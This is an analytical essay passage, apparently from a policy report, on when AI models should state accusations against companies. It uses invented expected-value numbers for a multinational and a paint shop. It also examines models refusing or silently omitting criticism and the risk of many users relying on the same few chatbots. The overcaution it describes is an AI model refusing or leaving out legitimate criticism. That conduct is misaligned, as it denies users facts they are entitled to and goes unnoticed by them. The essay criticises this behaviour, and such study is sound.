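Suppose that Tarrowby is a multinational and that a court has also fined a two-person paint shop for dumping solvent. Using invented numbers, B is 100 and H is 600 for Tarrowby. For the shop, B is 20, because the fine concerns fewer people, and H is 780, because the owners would struggle to recover from a false accusation. The model should accuse Tarrowby only if the chance of being wrong is below 14.3% (100/700), and the shop only if it is below 2.5% (20/800).

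Assume, as in the earlier example about legal costs, that 10% of the accusations the model makes from memory are false, compared with 1% of those it makes after reading the judgment. Suppose also that naming the judgment, so that readers can check it, halves the harm of a false accusation and doesn't change the benefit of a true one. A hedged version, such as "some have raised concerns", is assumed to provide only a fifth of the benefit of a direct accusation but do half the harm, because it spreads suspicion without telling readers what happened.

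| What the model writes | Tarrowby | Paint shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The accusation, from memory | +30 | −60 |
| The accusation, after reading the judgment | +93 | +12 |
| The same accusation, naming the judgment | +96 | +16 |
| A hedged version, after reading the judgment | +17 | 0 |

For Tarrowby, for example, the accusation from memory is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

Reading the judgment makes the biggest difference, because it turns the accusation against the shop from harmful to useful. Hedging loses most of the benefit in the Tarrowby case, and in the shop's case it is no better than saying nothing.

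Naming the source adds only a few points here, because the model is already unlikely to be wrong. It helps more when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the source is a newspaper investigation and the accusation has a 10% chance of being false. Naming the newspaper would raise the value of the statement about Tarrowby from 30 to 60. The value of the statement about the shop would rise from −60 to −21, which is still negative, so the model should leave it out or look for better evidence. These gains depend on the source being real and the model having read it, since an invented citation could make a false accusation more convincing.

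With these numbers, a model should be more willing to criticise the powerful target, which is the opposite of the behaviour the claim describes. This result doesn't depend much on the assumption that false accusations hurt small firms more. If H were 600 for both targets, the limit for the shop would still be only 3.2%, because the public gains less from learning about its fine.

One objection is that the rule lets a small benefit to many people outweigh serious harm to one innocent person. The rule is also too permissive by journalistic standards. It would allow a model to accuse Tarrowby when the accusation had a one in eight chance of being false, whereas the British press code requires care over accuracy however important the story is. A developer could therefore limit how likely any accusation may be to be false, and apply the rule only to accusations within that limit.

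The rule also needs care with private people, because a true statement about them can have little or no public value. When someone asks about a neighbour, a model has no good reason to mention the neighbour's decades-old shoplifting conviction, even if it is well documented.

### Can users find the facts elsewhere?

A developer could reply that an overcautious model does little harm because users have other sources. In the United States, most do. Reed's *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (2026) found that seven in ten adults use search engines for news at least some of the time, often because they want more detail or want to confirm a story.

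This is a reasonable reply when a model openly refuses. A user who reads "I can't help write accusations against a company" knows the model has withheld something and can search for it or try another model. A reporter who already has the Tarrowby judgment loses time but can write the sentence without help.

The reply is much weaker when models omit criticism, because users have to suspect that something is missing before they look for it. Someone who reads that Romania's hospitals are underfunded has no particular reason to search for the fires and corruption cases that chatbots largely left out.

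Some people who get news from chatbots check where it came from. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. That is a little under half of chatbot news users, if they reported their habits accurately. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about the source.

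But a link helps only if it leads to the missing fact. If a profile of Tarrowby omits the fine, its links probably lead to pages about the company's products and profits. And 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so a model may also influence how readers judge the sources they check. This use is especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free and other sources are harder to find.

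Switching to a search engine may not avoid the problem. Google restricts its AI summaries for breaking news but shows them for broader questions about events in the news. Months after the fine, a search for Tarrowby's environmental record may therefore return another model's summary.

The newspaper research also gives some reason for doubt. If people could easily replace a local paper with online sources, closures should have mattered less in states with high internet use, but Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between those states and others. But their data end in 2015, and a good AI search tool might find local records much more easily than people could then.

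### When many people rely on the same few models

A single cautious newspaper can do damage. According to research cited by Gao and colleagues, local media played down a pollution scandal involving the chemical company DuPont, the area's largest employer. But another newspaper can publish what the first leaves out, and journalists have a reason to do so. Dyck and colleagues found that reporters who broke a story about corporate fraud were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job.

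This protection is weaker if reporters at different newspapers rely on the same model. Suppose three reporters read the Tarrowby judgment themselves, and each has an independent 20% chance of overlooking the fine. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all instead use the same AI summary, which has a 20% chance of omitting the fine, the chance that all three miss it is 20%.

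A few chatbots already dominate. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT. Gemini came second at 24%, followed by Microsoft's Copilot at 17%. An update to ChatGPT can therefore change what tens of millions of people read, and they may not notice.

This worry assumes that models omit the same things, but the evidence for that is mixed. The Oversight Board's test showed that refusals differ widely between models, so a user refused by one may be able to get help from another. But eight chatbots produced the descriptions of Romania's hospitals, which suggests that models can share omissions, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

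Concentration also makes mistakes easier to correct. When xAI rewrote Grok 4 Fast's standing instructions, it removed most of the model's refusals for everyone who used the product. Persuading hundreds of cautious editors to change their habits would take much longer. But a developer can only correct an omission it knows about, and omissions attract fewer complaints than refusals because users rarely notice them.

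Researchers could measure how often models omit the same findings by asking several models to summarize the same court judgments and recording what each summary leaves out. If two models each omitted 20% of the findings independently, about 4% of the findings would be missing from both summaries. If close to 20% were missing from both, a user who read the second summary would learn almost nothing that the first had left out.
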